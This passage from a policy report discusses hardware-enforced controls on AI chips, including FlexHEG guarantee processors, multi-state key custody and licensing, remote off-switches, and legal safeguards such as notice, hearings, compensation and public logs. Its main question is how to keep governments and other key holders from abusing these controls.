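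Rival countries could also each supply a guarantee processor, with the chip running only when both processors agreed. That would stop either country from secretly loosening the rules, but either could halt the chip by making its own processor disagree. Requiring only two of three processors to agree would reduce this risk.

A rule can be public and properly signed and still be an abuse. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a controlling group of states that agrees to slow a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. Dalrymple also wants rules that can change about every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI catastrophe. An owner's chips could then stop working before the owner had read the new rule.

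FlexHEG could also include the ordinary operating licences that its openness is supposed to improve on. The 2024 report said the devices would not let governments intervene in particular chips at will. A year later, Aarne and Petrie discussed an optional licence for each device, signed by the government of the country where it was used, and acknowledged that the government could abuse it. They suggested accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. With seven states (the last row of the table), a wrongful stoppage almost never happens, but a justified one succeeds only 21% of the time. Real states might do better against an obvious smuggler, because they would share evidence, but a single state protecting him could keep his chips running.

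The reports also propose some permissions that nobody could revoke. Small clusters could always run anything, and a model approved as safe could stay approved forever. Aarne and Petrie compare these permissions to a bill of rights but think they would be very hard to build into early versions. They would protect a university or a hospital far better than a company training a leading model, which needs thousands of chips working together.

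### Proposals from 2026

More recent proposals focus on who should hold the keys. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, treats control of the key that signs computing licences as the real source of authority. The key might be held by a regulator, an escrow agent (a neutral party that keeps it for the others), or a group of elected or appointed representatives, a minimum number of whom must agree to use it. The keyholders would decide slowly, off the chip, whether the system had done harm and how much computing to allow next. The chip would then enforce that budget quickly, without contacting anyone.

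This would protect owners from interruptions between decisions, because a running system would never depend on reaching the authority. The hardware would also cap the budget that any licence could grant. An owner worried about abuse would want a minimum as well, since a hostile key holder could still set the next budget to zero.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, considers the problem from the perspective of countries that buy chips but don't design them. He proposes a multilateral body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, and a common chip standard with FlexHEG-style attestation. He wants countries to be able to keep using AI models that anyone can download, with safeguards in the hardware. He cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that the United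 States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

That imbalance makes the voting rule harder to agree on. The United States has little reason to accept one vote among many, but countries with few chips have little reason to accept the switch without a vote. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a seat as one approver. This would give them some power to block new rules, but a government that had quarrelled with the rest of its bloc would again be unable to block them.

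### Notice, a hearing and compensation

Technical safeguards help both smugglers and honest owners. Legal safeguards help honest owners much more, because using them means explaining to a court or regulator where the chips came from, which a smuggler can't safely do.

A law could require the holder of the switch to give notice, perhaps the fourteen days that Anderson and Fuloria suggested for meters, and written reasons specific enough for the owner to answer. The owner would then get a hearing before someone other than the official who wanted to switch off the chips. Where waiting would be dangerous, the holder could act first, but the hearing would have to follow within days. The law would have to define that exception narrowly, or officials could give every owner as little time as they gave Anthropic.

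Licensing also needs a rule for delays, because an authority can stop a chip by not answering an application. If the authority had not given a reasoned refusal by a fixed date, a court could use the backup key to issue a temporary licence that lasted until the authority did so. The judge would not have to decide a complicated case within a week, and the authority would gain nothing by delaying.

Court review matters most when a government holds the switch. Because US export-control law largely excludes such review, Congress would have to write a right to it into any law that required a remote off switch. Sastry and colleagues also suggest consumer advocates inside the regulator, advisory boards and public reports on the regulator's activities. They would reserve controls on computing for harms too large to compensate afterwards, and would review the technical thresholds at least once a year.

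Compensation would weaken threats as well as make up for losses. In the earlier example, the owner of 10,000 chips would give up as much as $4 million to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a month's shutdown. If he expected to recover three-quarters of any loss from the switch's holder, he would give up at most $1 million. Having to pay compensation might also make governments less eager to hold the switch. Anderson and Fuloria asked whether a regulator would still want to control everything "if it acquires liability along with power".

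A public log would record every stop command, refusal and late renewal, with the date, the reason and the people who approved it. An owner could then check whether competitors had been treated better. Chips could be designed to carry out a stop command only after verifying proof that it was in the log. Refusals would be harder to record reliably because the chip receives no message to check, so the law would have to require the authority to log every application as it arrived. Immediate publication could warn other smugglers or reveal how many chips a company owned, but the log could keep those details confidential for a few months.

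### What has been built

Some of these safeguards have worked for years in other systems. Britain's smart-meter network has rate limits, nuclear weapons have permissive action links, and many cryptocurrency owners require several signatures to move their funds. Open-source designs for security processors also exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra. None of this shows that the same methods would withstand an attack by a government that possessed the chips.

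FlexHEG is still mostly a design. The team behind the 2024 report was building a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor. He also finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chip licences that need several countries' signatures, court-held backup keys and reserves of emergency computing exist only on paper, as do the multilateral bodies that would oversee them. Notice, hearings and compensation need no new hardware, but no country is known to have enacted them for cases where AI chips are disabled remotely.

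Some technical choices will be hard to change once factories start making the chips. Dalrymple wants FlexHEG's voting rules to be updatable, so that one government could start the scheme and others could join later, but the first government would have to agree to share its power. Petrie's off-switch would be harder to change because the public key is part of the circuit. An authority that already had the matching private key could divide it among seven countries, but none of them could be sure that the authority had not kept a copy.
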